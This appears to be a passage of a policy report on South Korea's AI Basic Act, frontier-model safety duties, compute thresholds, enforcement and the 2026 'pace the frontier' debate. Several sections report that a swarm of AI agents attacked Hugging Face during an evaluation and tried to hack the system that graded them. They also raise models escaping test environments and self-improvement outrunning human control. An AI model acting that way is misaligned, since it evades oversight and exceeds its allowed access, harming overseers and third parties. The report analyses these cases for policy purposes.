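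People who want AI to grow faster also criticize the combined law. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, notes that Korea was the first country to put AI strategy, promotion and regulation into a single statute. It warns that flaws in any one of the three will weaken the others.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a separate agency, which several countries have tried for nuclear power and finance. It works like the regulator in the example that counts only public harm, as long as the government cannot easily overrule it or replace its head. Korea already has a model in its data protection agency, which Min considers the only enforcement agency with real power. In an interview with Kim Seong-i (2026), Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights said the Human Rights Commission should be involved in assessments of AI's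 effect on human rights, which an industry-minded ministry should not run alone. But the commission's recommendations to MSIT cannot stop a launch.

Fixed triggers take the choice away from whoever is in charge. A statute could, for example, bar the release of any model that fails a set test of whether it helps hackers. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can still prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as the government fixes them in advance. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and suggested that changes to the rules might take effect only after two years.

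AI changes a lot in two years, and an outdated test could block safe models or miss dangerous ones. It also matters whether the threshold is written into the statute. Park shows that MSIT changed how Korea's act works through decrees and guidelines, without going back to the National Assembly. If the ministry can rewrite the threshold itself, developers have little reason to believe it will stick to it.

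Outside auditors can stop a ministry from relying on a developer's optimistic estimates. In the example, though, the promoting state knows exactly how large the harm is and still allows the launch. An auditor who confirms the figure would change that decision only if publication raised the government's expected loss from a scandal above 2, which is how much more it gains from launching than from enforcing. Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays may also be reluctant to publish bad news.

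Liability in court does not depend on the ministry. If the firm had to pay for all the harm it caused, spending 2 on safety would save it 4 in expected damages. It would still spend the money if it expected to pay for only slightly more than half of the harm. In practice, victims may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model they cannot examine. Bang (2026), in *Regulatory Governance of AI in the Generative AI Era*, warns that blame can pass from AI companies to the people who use their systems at work, such as doctors, and proposes changing the burden of proof. Even then, no firm can pay more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the worst disasters.

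Defenders of a combined ministry reply that a separate agency would have less expertise. It would have to compete for scarce engineers and would lose the ministry's early contact with developers. *Redefining Digital Sovereignty* describes a similar problem in cybersecurity, where governments that depend on technology firms find it harder to oversee them. An agency that has to rely entirely on what developers tell it could also be captured.

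Park blames uneven knowledge of AI in Korea's National Assembly for faults in the act, such as overlapping rules on AI-generated content. When the Assembly's current science and technology committee formed in 2024, eleven of its twenty members were former journalists and only three had a background in science or technology. But the committee worked closely with MSIT on the bill, so access to the promoting ministry did not prevent those faults.

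The sceptics can accept much of this reply, because testing a model and deciding on its release are different jobs. The engineers could stay close to the developers, while a body with no stake in sales decides whether a model is safe enough. That body would need the right to see the raw test results and question the engineers directly. Otherwise the ministry could still control the decision by choosing what information to pass on.

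## The case that countries catching up should not slow down first

An independent safety body in Seoul could hold back a Korean model, but not one that an American or Chinese company releases elsewhere. Many people in Korean industry and universities therefore think Korea should not slow its own developers before the leading countries slow theirs.

The argument is that a country behind in AI would have less control over the technology if it slowed down first. Korea's models, for example, trail the best American and Chinese ones. If Korea delayed them, more dangerous models would still appear abroad on schedule, and Koreans would face the same attacks and accidents. Korea would also fall further behind, and it might never regain the lost ground because developers increasingly use today's models to build the next ones. Koreans would then depend on foreign models, and foreign companies would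 decide how safe those models are.

In July 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister who heads MSIT, warned against depending on foreign AI. He asked whether Koreans could keep using foreign AI services if the price rose 20 or 100 times (Seo, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"*). Ha Jung-woo of the presidential National AI Strategy Committee called the years to 2030 the "golden time" of the AI race, as Ahn reported in September. A one-year pause would use up about a quarter of that time.

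### The leaders call for a slowdown

The dispute began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could move faster than people could understand and control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

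OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not propose a halt. In the first of his plan's three steps, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

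Amodei also thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead in AI, which has little appeal for a country trying to catch up. Some Americans were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a good reason to ask who should set the pace, but it does not reduce the danger.

In Korea, Ahn and colleagues gathered reactions two days after the essay. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University said Korean models were not yet at the level that worried the American companies, and that a slowdown by those companies might help Korea narrow the gap. An employee of a Korean model developer shared that hope but feared that the leaders' safety standards would become global standards and keep followers out.

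Korea also sells memory chips for AI data centres, and Lee thought weaker competition could reduce demand for them. Choi Byung-ho, also of Korea University, disagreed, because research on controlling AI needs a lot of computing capacity too.

### Bae's reply

Bae answered in a social media post on 16 September. Koreans were calling the American proposal *sokdo jojeol*, or "speed control", and he wrote that AI needed *sokdo chaegim*, "speed responsibility", instead. As Ahn reported, Bae said Korea had no room to slow down. He said a country already ahead could adjust its speed, but slowing down was an entirely different matter for one still catching up and creating new markets.

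Bae expected the gap between countries with and without the most advanced AI to affect their security as well as their economies. He said Korea should speed up research and industrial use but have effective safeguards. Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea reports that Bae wanted faster safeguards against deepfakes, cyberattacks, threats to privacy and changes in jobs. That list overlaps only partly with Amodei's worries, which centre on losing control of AI. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*, read the post as an official decision to speed up.

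Bae's distinction gives Korea a good reason not to pause alone, but a weaker reason to reject the joint limits that Amodei proposed. Suppose a Korean developer is 12 months behind the leader. If only the Korean developer stops for six months, the gap grows to 18 months. If only the leader stops, it shrinks to six, and if both stop, it stays at 12.

### The seminar of 1 October

The National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on the dispute in Seoul on 1 October. Kim Dong-won reports that about 70 people attended, including officials from MSIT and the data protection agency, and staff from the AI safety institute. Lee Won-tae, chair of the committee's special security panel, said Korea had to move quickly both to develop frontier AI and to secure and control it.

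Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, argued most directly against slowing down. He said AI was moving beyond superintelligence to systems that improve themselves, and that slowing down could make Korea's gap with the big foreign companies permanent and leave it more dependent on them. Seo quotes him as saying that Korea should first reach self-improving AI and only then consider slowing down, for example by adding safeguards in line with the global trend.

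In Kim Dong-won's milder account, Kim Sung-hoon asks for safeguards while Korea acquires the technology. The difference matters because Amodei fears that self-improvement could outrun human control, and safeguards added only afterwards may come too late. Kim Sung-hoon also has a commercial interest, since Upstage is one of the three teams that MSIT promised chips in its model competition.

Korea's current rules classify AI by where people use it or by how much computing went into training it. Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, doubted that these categories could capture the risks of frontier models, which are becoming more general and harder to predict. Choi called for further technical and legal measures. If Choi is right, Korea still lacks some of the safeguards that Bae promised.

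Lee Han-ul calls for independent testing and control, along with international cooperation. This responds to the fear of dependence without requiring Korea to win the AI race, because a country that can test foreign models does not have to rely on their developers' claims about safety.

Ha accepted that advances in AI had increased the danger, but said the important thing was to find a way for Korea to become a leading AI power. The committee would help ministries balance catching up quickly with early security work. Park Jong-jin describes the plan as building Korea's own models while speeding up testing and control even more.

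### Rules that cost more than they protect

ITIF had made a related argument in September 2025, a year before the dispute. It objected to rules in Korea's AI Basic Act that it thought would slow developers down without making AI much safer. ITIF wanted the National Assembly to drop the compute threshold for safety duties. It argued that a threshold that covers large language models might miss powerful vision models, and that small adjustments after training can greatly change what a model does.

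ITIF also opposed mandatory labels on AI-generated content, because people can strip out watermarks and Koreans would still see unlabelled material on foreign sites. It warned that companies could complete the required risk reports without improving their products. It also objected to requiring large foreign companies, such as those with more than a million daily users in Korea, to have a Korean representative even if their AI posed little risk.

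Some of ITIF's other proposals would directly help national champions. It wanted the government to stop giving small firms priority for support, because large firms can better afford expensive research and compete abroad. It also criticised the act for directing the government to fund particular kinds of research on ethics and safety. That objection fits badly with Bae's promise of better brakes, because developing them takes safety research.

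ITIF still supported some oversight. It wanted Korea's AI safety institute to test models after companies deployed them, track failures and publish its findings. Such tests can reveal faults that appear only in a real hospital or bank. But they come too late if a model has already helped someone make a biological weapon, or if its developer has let anyone download it and so cannot recall it.

### Testing, reporting and pauses

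The case against slowing down first gives countries that are catching up little reason to refuse testing. If outside testers need three weeks to examine a finished model, its release may come three weeks later, but the developer can train the next one in the meantime. Reporting incidents should take even less time, and countries that are behind have a particular reason to want incident reporting, because they can learn from the leaders' accidents before their own models are able to cause similar ones.

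Several Korean companies made this distinction themselves. Lee Jeong-su, who runs the language-data company Flitto, told Ahn and colleagues that testing had fallen far behind AI development. Kang Ba-rom of Selectstar, which sells AI testing, called for outside checks before release and monitoring afterwards.

Deciding what should happen when a model fails a test is harder. The developer can ignore the testers unless they can delay the model's release, which amounts to the power to pause that model. In the United States, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models.

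Many people in Korea also accept stronger limits once a model reaches the market or starts acting on people's behalf. In *"200㎞ 달려도 도로에선 100㎞"…한국 AI, 어디서 브레이크 걸까*, Kim (2026) compares this to a car that can reach 200 kilometres an hour but keeps to 100 on the road. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the company ThinkforBL, similarly wanted research to continue while society decided separately how far to use the results.

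A rule that applied only to products would cost a follower some sales but let its research continue. However, a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, so such a rule would not have stopped them. Outside evaluators working at OpenAI might have noticed the danger earlier. A Korean developer could admit such evaluators without stopping its research, though it would have to trust them with its secrets.

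Some proposals in Korea go further. Ahn reported that at a government strategy meeting on 25 November, which Bae attended, the law professor Yoon Hye-sun suggested AI liability insurance and licences for AI researchers and developers. Insurance would add to a follower's costs but need not delay its work. Licences could delay it if the government issued them slowly or refused them.

### As the follower gets closer

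A pause in Korea would do little for the world's safety while Korean models are weak. Choi Byung-ho said in September that no Korean model could yet escape control and steal or destroy things. Part of Amodei's own reasoning supports the Korean position. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Researchers could learn just as little from pausing Korean models today.

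But a model is just as dangerous when another country has a better one. If Korea's best developer is a year behind, by September 2027 it will have models about as capable as those that alarmed Amodei in September 2026. People who oppose slowing down can reply that defenders will have better tools by then and that Korea can copy the leaders' safety methods, but those methods help only if Korean developers take the time to use them.

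Bae himself has pointed out how quickly a follower can catch up. In July he cited Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI that challenged the best American models at relatively low cost. He wanted Korea to attempt a frontier model too. The better his policy works, the sooner Korea will be unable to argue that its models are too weak to matter.

A promise to add safeguards later is also hard to believe, because once Korea has a frontier model, its government will have the model's customers and investors to protect, and perhaps a lead over other countries that are catching up. Korea could make the promise more believable by setting now the point at which the safeguards take effect. For example, a law could require outside checks before any developer lets a model improve itself without close human supervision. This would not slow a developer whose models are still far from that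 point.

Kim Sung-hoon could reply that nobody can write good safeguards for a technology they do not yet have. The rules might also copy the habits of American companies, as the model developer's employee feared. These concerns justify revising the rules as Korea learns more, but not waiting until its developers have built the technology.

### If every follower waits

Any country behind the leader can make the same argument. If ten followers each account for 2 percent of the danger, each can call its own share negligible, even though together they account for 20 percent. China could make the argument too, as long as its best models trail the American ones.

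If the countries catching up don't slow down first, that would be left to the United States, whose government does not want to lose its edge over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The Americans have another reason not to slow down if Korean companies hope to catch up when they do.

Supporters of this position can reply that they are asking the leaders to go first, not refusing limits forever. The leaders create most of the danger and would lose less from a delay. Kim Sung-hoon's reference to the "global trend" leaves room for Korea to join them later. But that offer helps only if the leaders know what limits Korea would accept and when.

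The kind of limit also matters. ABC News reports that Amodei suggested several international agreements. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and a harder one would require tests before release. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

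A limit on the pace of AI progress would suit a follower less well than a missile cap suited two well-armed rivals. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on an ability scale and the follower's score 80. If both may gain only 10 points a year, the follower stays 20 points behind. At the same pace, a ceiling of 120 would stop the leader after two years and let the follower catch up after four. Followers therefore have good reason to prefer ceilings on dangerous abilities to limits on pace, provided testers can measure those abilities.

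Korean developers also argue that the country needs a say in whatever the leaders agree on. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI company 42Maru, urged Korea to host a United Nations AI hub and strengthen its safety institute so it could help write international rules. Korea can do both without first building the world's best model.

The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* would give countries that are catching up a larger role on different grounds. It argues that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should have a central role in setting testing and reporting standards. It also proposes that a body with support beyond any one coalition should have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Countries catching up would have more reason to accept limits from such a body than from their competitors, but the leading countries would have to give up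 some control.

By November the leaders had begun to act on some of the easier measures. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and that the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Korea would not be going first if it adopted similar measures now. Amodei still considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he wanted a law to limit the speed of self-improvement. Until the leaders accept such a limit, Korea can object that it would be slowing down alone.

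## Whether Korea's AI Basic Act binds any frontier developer

Korea has put safety duties on frontier developers without waiting for the United States or China. Since 22 January 2026, Article 32 of its AI Basic Act has required companies with the most powerful models to manage their risks, respond to accidents and report to MSIT. It is unclear whether any company has to follow these rules yet. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply earlier, in August 2025, although officials called Korea's the world's first legal safety duties for frontier AI, according to Jie.

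### From 19 bills to one act

Korean legislators first introduced a general AI bill in 2021, but it lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in 2024. Members of the new Assembly had introduced 19 AI bills by November 2024, or 20 by the count in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. A subcommittee merged them into one text that month. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, leaving companies a year to prepare.

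On the day the act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) summarised it under three headings: bodies to run AI policy, support for the industry, and a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI. The summary did not mention safety duties for frontier models, which officials presented a year later as a world first.

The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the act. One chapter of the current text provides for master plans, a presidential council, a policy centre and the AI safety institute, and is followed by chapters on industry and on ethics and trust. Lawmakers often say that 80 to 90 percent of the act is promotion, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That figure is about right if promotion means everything except the duties on companies, including the definitions, the safety institute and the penalties. Only six of the act's more than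 40 articles impose duties on companies, and one of those six only asks them to make an effort.

### What a frontier developer would have to do

Article 32 itself is short. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks over the whole life of its AI, set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the minister. The government's enforcement decree determines which AI falls under the article. It has to meet all three of these conditions:

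- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it could do broad and serious harm to people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The first condition is a total number of operations, but some English accounts, including Lee's, describe it as a rate of 10²⁶ operations per second, which would take more than 40 billion of today's best chips.

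MSIT's guidelines supply the practical detail. They are not legally binding, but Eichen, in a guide for the privacy association IAPP, considers them the best available indication of how the law will work.

If a developer concludes that a model it has trained meets all three conditions, it first looks for risks such as bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse. It draws on research, past accidents and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as a hostile user would. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then judges how severe, likely and manageable each risk is. The developer chooses countermeasures, with stricter approval for more serious risks, and repeats the assessment to see whether they worked. It updates the assessment every quarter.

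The developer also needs a team for accidents, again independent of its business interests, to define what counts as an incident and watch for early warning signs. The developer must tell MSIT about a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days and report how it resolved the incident within 15 days. The guidelines' examples of incidents range from leaks of personal information to loss of control.

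Finally, the developer files documents on both systems with MSIT. It has three months from the day it determines that the model meets the conditions, and one month to file again if it finds new risks or makes a change that increases them.

These procedures resemble the safety frameworks that leading American developers have published for themselves, and a careful company would lose little by following them. But they do not stop a careless company from releasing its model, because the developer's own staff assess the risks and MSIT does not have to approve the result. If a developer decides in March that its model meets the conditions and releases it in April, its documents are not due until June. Lee reports a similar criticism, that the act's paperwork is mostly about process and does little to ensure that the systems are safe.

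### The draft notice of August 2026

In August 2026 MSIT consulted on a draft notice that would turn some of this guidance into binding rules. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group, described and criticised the draft in its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026).

The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). This matters because developers now do much of their training after the first long run. A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its first run and 4 × 10²⁵ afterwards would cross the threshold only if both counted. But the draft lets developers exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities, and it doesn't define the phrase. A developer just above the threshold could try to use that exception to get below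 it.

BSA's best objection concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a foreign developer uses 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, and a Korean company uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to adapt it. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. If the adaptation counts as a "substantial modification", the Korean company takes on every duty under Article 32, including assessing training it never saw. The original developer has none, because its model was below the threshold.

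BSA proposes that the company making the change be responsible only for the risks it adds. That would be fairer to the Korean company, but BSA also opposes making the original developer automatically responsible for what others do with its model. In this example, nobody would then have a duty under Article 32 to assess the original model. MSIT could avoid that by requiring the original developer to hand over its test results, though it would need a way to make a foreign company comply.

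BSA also thinks the reporting deadlines are too short. California normally allows 15 days to report a critical incident, and requires a report within 24 hours only if someone is in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours under a law that takes effect in 2027, according to Kim Dong-won. Korea's first deadline is strict by comparison, though a company can report within a day that something has happened without knowing why. BSA has a stronger case against the final deadline, because finding the cause of a failure in a large model can take longer than 15 days.

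The draft's definition of an incident may matter more than its deadlines. A company must report when a risk has materialised or when a malfunction, or something similar, has seriously harmed public safety. If staff stop a model from escaping its test environment, the developer could argue that it has nothing to report. BSA wants an even narrower definition, limited to harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. It warns that a broad one would overwhelm MSIT with reports of trivial errors. But regulators can learn a lot from near misses, and a separate report with a longer deadline would not interfere with urgent cases.

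BSA mainly asked MSIT to wait. In March 2026 the ministry had set up a working group of academics, companies and civil society organisations to review the act, and BSA expects the group to consider whether a compute threshold is still the right test. BSA says that if MSIT doesn't wait, companies might prepare for rules that soon change. That would be a real problem once companies have to comply, but it is a small one while few or none do. For the same reason, this is a good time for MSIT to settle the rules.

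### How far away the threshold is

To estimate how long a developer needs to reach 10²⁶ operations, multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 40 percent is a reasonable share. Consider a Korean team with 753 of these chips, roughly the scale of MSIT's support for one team in its model competition:

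753 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

That comes to about 5.9 × 10²² operations a day. The team would need about 1,700 days, or more than four and a half years, to reach Korea's threshold.

| B200 chips | Days to reach 10²⁵ | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 753 | 171 | 1,708 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 129 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 | 13 |

These figures are rough. Developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic can nearly halve the training times, while very large clusters tend to waste more of their capacity. But with any plausible correction, 753 chips would still need more than a year to train a model covered by Article 32.

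The National Human Rights Commission recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which could have covered a national champion in its first round of large-scale training if the model also met the other two conditions. As the table shows, a team that used its six months of promised chips to train a single model would just pass 10²⁵ but reach only about a tenth of MSIT's threshold of 10²⁶. The champions would stay below MSIT's threshold unless they found far more computing capacity elsewhere.

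Korean developers may well reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to ZDNet Korea, Bae said in November that Korea would receive 260,000 GPUs as planned. If one developer used 10,000 B200s, less than 4 percent of that number, it could cross the threshold in a little over four months. Article 32 could therefore apply to a Korean company in 2027 or 2028. By then, however, better training methods may let developers build a model as dangerous as today's best with far fewer operations.

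### Why no model met the test in January

10²⁶ operations is not much computation for the largest American developers. A company with 100,000 B200 chips could perform that many in two weeks. Yet Jie reports that when the act took effect, the Korean government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the test.

On compute alone, at least one model, xAI's Grok 4, probably exceeds Korea's threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released that July. Developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders estimate them from evidence such as the size of a company's data centre. But Epoch's estimate would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the threshold.

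The second condition cannot have excluded every model either, because some model is always the state of the art. The remaining explanations are that officials ignored outside estimates and waited for a developer to confirm its own figure, or that they thought no model could yet do broad and serious harm.

The second explanation has become harder to defend since January. OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and Ha Jung-woo has said that models such as Claude Mythos are so good at hacking that governments will restrict their export. It would be odd for the government to consider a model too dangerous to export but not dangerous enough to regulate under Article 32. The article's three conditions had not changed when Kim Dong-won described it in mid-November, and he named no developer that met them.

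The two conditions that depend on judgement also make the law easy to avoid. The filing deadline runs from the developer's own determination that its model meets the test, so a developer that considers its model less than state of the art, or unlikely to do widespread harm, can choose not to file. MSIT can investigate if it suspects a violation, but it would have to challenge the developer's judgement with less information than the developer has. Korea could fix this simply by requiring every developer above a compute threshold to notify MSIT and letting officials decide on the other two conditions.

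The act may also not cover models that a company uses only internally. Eichen explains that it defines an AI developer as an entity that develops and provides AI. At a seminar on 16 November, Kang Ji-won of the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee said that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the act. Kim Dong-won reports that Kang did not think this reading was necessarily right, but wanted the government to rule it out.

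The same argument would be more worrying if a frontier developer made it. AI companies use their strongest models in their own research before selling them, and may never sell some of them. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation. If "provides" means offering a model to customers, Article 32 would not apply at the stage when that accident happened.

### High-impact AI and labels

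The act's other two sets of duties concern more familiar harms. One set applies to high-impact AI, which means systems in listed areas that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. In CSET's translation, the list includes drinking water, nuclear facilities, school assessment and police use of face recognition. Companies must have a plan for managing risks, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep a human in charge and keep records.

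The guidelines exclude many systems from the high-impact category if a person with real authority reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision. In January the government thought no service in Korea counted as high-impact AI, though highly autonomous cars might later. It also thought no model met the frontier test, so only one of the act's three sets of duties seemed to apply to anyone at first.

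That set, on transparency, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and to label what it produces. Realistic fake images, sound and video need a label that people can see or hear. Other content may carry an invisible mark if the company also tells the user once. These rules matter for fraud and elections, but labels don't prevent someone from using a model to hack.

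The act exempts AI developed and used exclusively for national defence or security. A commercial model that the army also uses should therefore still fall under it. Article 32's duties would not apply to a frontier model that the military built for itself, however dangerous it was.

### Orders and fines

When MSIT suspects a violation, its officials can demand data, visit the company and inspect its records. If they confirm the violation, the ministry can order the company to stop and remedy it. The law firm Cooley says MSIT can also suspend a service that threatens safety. That power is the closest the act comes to letting the ministry stop a frontier model.

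A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of at most 30 million won, a tiny fraction of the value of the chips promised to each Korean team. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least €35 million, about 2,000 times as much.

Jie reports that MSIT issues fines only when a company ignores an order. But the Future of Privacy Forum and Cooley both list two violations that can lead directly to a fine: failing to tell users they are dealing with AI, such as a chatbot, and failing to appoint a representative in Korea when a foreign company is required to have one. Neither lists a violation of Article 32. A company that never assesses the risks of a frontier model therefore first gets an order and a chance to comply.

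An order would probably still matter to a Korean developer that relies on MSIT for chips, and banks and hospitals might stop using a model if the government told them it was unsafe. But the act adds little to this pressure.

### The grace period

MSIT began planning to delay the fines long before the act took effect. In June 2025 it told the planning team of the new president, Lee Jae-myung, that it might suspend them temporarily, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*. Companies were asking for further relief. One lawmaker proposed postponing the act until January 2029. In December 2025, Startup Alliance found that 98 percent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready for the act.

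Accounts differ on what the resulting grace period suspends. Eichen and Cooley describe a year without fines, and Eichen warns that MSIT can still issue corrective orders during it. Jie, reporting on MSIT's January briefing, writes that the ministry would not carry out fact-finding investigations either. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, also describes investigations as suspended, but mentions an exception for serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

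These accounts are largely consistent. When MSIT published its draft decree in November 2025, it described a period without fines, and by January it had promised to hold back investigations too. The ministry still has its powers under this promise, so Eichen is right that it could issue an order. But officials who do not investigate will seldom find a violation to correct.

The exception is of limited use for frontier AI. It lets MSIT investigate after someone has died, but Article 32 is meant to make developers find dangers beforehand. MSIT could have kept the grace period for labels and high-impact AI, where thousands of small companies needed time to learn the rules, without extending it to frontier developers, since a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations can also afford legal help with compliance.

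Officials said they might extend the grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions. Accounts of the act up to mid-November 2026 mention advice and amendments but no investigation or fine under Article 32. In July, Lee regarded an extension beyond January 2027 as undecided and argued against it. She wanted the government to raise the fines and to phase in enforcement by type of duty, as the EU has done.

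### What companies and legislators asked for

Labelling was the main issue in the act's first year. By late September, MSIT's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, Cho Byeo-ri of the Electronic Times reports. Of these, 212 concerned transparency and 117 concerned whether a system counted as high-impact AI. Companies complained, for example, that an invisible watermark was hardly worth using because they still had to tell the user separately.

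The government began revising its guidelines in September because of the confusion over high-impact AI, according to the Seoul Shinmun. Cho also quotes Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, who wanted the criteria set out in the act or a binding decree instead of a ministerial notice, so that companies could predict how the law would apply to them. Companies need the same predictability from Article 32, but its two vaguer conditions leave even more room for interpretation.

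In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, asked for 19 changes to the act. The Busan Ilbo reports that it complained, among other things, that AI for a company's own staff faced the same rules as services for customers. A broad exemption for internal AI would widen the gap that Kang had found. The government could exempt an office assistant that summarises meetings without exempting a frontier model that writes the code for its successor.

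Legislators first amended the act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. The last of those changes came into force on 21 July 2026 and were mostly about promotion and access. Public bodies now have to consider AI products first when making purchases, Edaily reports, and the government gives more support to people who have difficulty using AI.

Nine more amendment bills followed between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn, 2026). Several deal with labels on AI-generated content. One would exempt simple edits such as colour correction, and another would require model developers to add a machine-readable mark and companies using their models to add a visible one. Others cover training data, children, security in public bodies and the use of AI to assign work to employees.

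Two of the bills are closer to frontier safety. In one, Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party and 11 colleagues propose that companies define in advance what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. These requirements would apply regardless of the agent's training compute, and an engineer can check a limit on permissions.

The other bill comes from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that the act has only general rules on high-impact AI and lacks proper safety management for high-risk models. This criticism is odd given that the act contains Article 32, unless the sponsors think the article has no practical effect.

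Designation would solve some of the problems with the compute threshold. Officials could act against a dangerous model trained with little compute, and a developer could not escape the rules by declaring its own model harmless. But officials would have to choose to act, perhaps against a model the government had paid for. A developer could expect them to hesitate, as sceptics of a combined ministry predict. The bill would be more credible if it listed test results that require the government to designate a model, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help.

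### The decisions of 6 November

By October 2026, members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 over the previous Assembly's four years. The National AI Strategy Committee responded on 6 November by adopting principles for all ministries to follow when writing AI laws. Cho reports that Ha Jung-woo, who chaired the meeting, said the principles would make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public.

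Kim Dong-won describes four principles: ministries should build on the AI Basic Act, fill the gap in defence and security, make regulation more predictable for companies, and respond quickly to harm from AI. In practice, they should amend existing laws before proposing new ones and clarify companies' current duties instead of adding more. For defence, however, the committee wants ministries to consider a separate law first. Such a law could eventually put some limits on military models, depending on what it contains.

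The principle on harm allows new legislation only when a danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights has become real and existing law cannot deal with it. This is reasonable for a new kind of fraud, where the first cases show legislators what to prohibit, but it is a poor rule for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the first case might be a disaster. The committee could have allowed ministries to act on evidence from tests as well as on actual harm.

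At the same meeting the committee set up seven task forces. One, on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), reports directly to Ha and has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen Korea's AI action plan. Another has until March to design security checks for AI and at least three scenarios for failures at AI data centres. A third will test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean chips.

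The government deserves credit for preparing for superintelligence at all, and the deadlines will make the results easier to judge. But the action plan sets tasks for ministries and puts no duties on developers. The task force's proposals would change what a frontier developer may do only if the government turned them into amendments to the act or the decree, and the government's own principles now discourage new duties.

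MSIT is also writing a national plan for AI safety, which it aims to finish in December 2026. About 25 people from AI companies, public bodies and research are helping to draft it (Kim Mi-jung, 2026, *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*). The plan is due just before the first year of the grace period ends, so MSIT could use it to announce when it will start enforcing Article 32 and which models it thinks the article covers.

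## Whether Japan, Taiwan and Singapore can restrain developers without fines

Korea's AI Basic Act lets MSIT impose a small fine on a frontier developer that defies an order, but the general AI rules of Japan, Taiwan and Singapore contain no fines. Officials there advise companies, publicise failings and choose which products to buy. They also have older laws on matters such as privacy and medical devices. Supporters of this approach expect companies to listen because they value their reputations and government contracts.

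### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The government's English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles, and only Article 7 puts a firm duty on businesses. Companies that develop AI products, provide them or use AI in their work "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the act.

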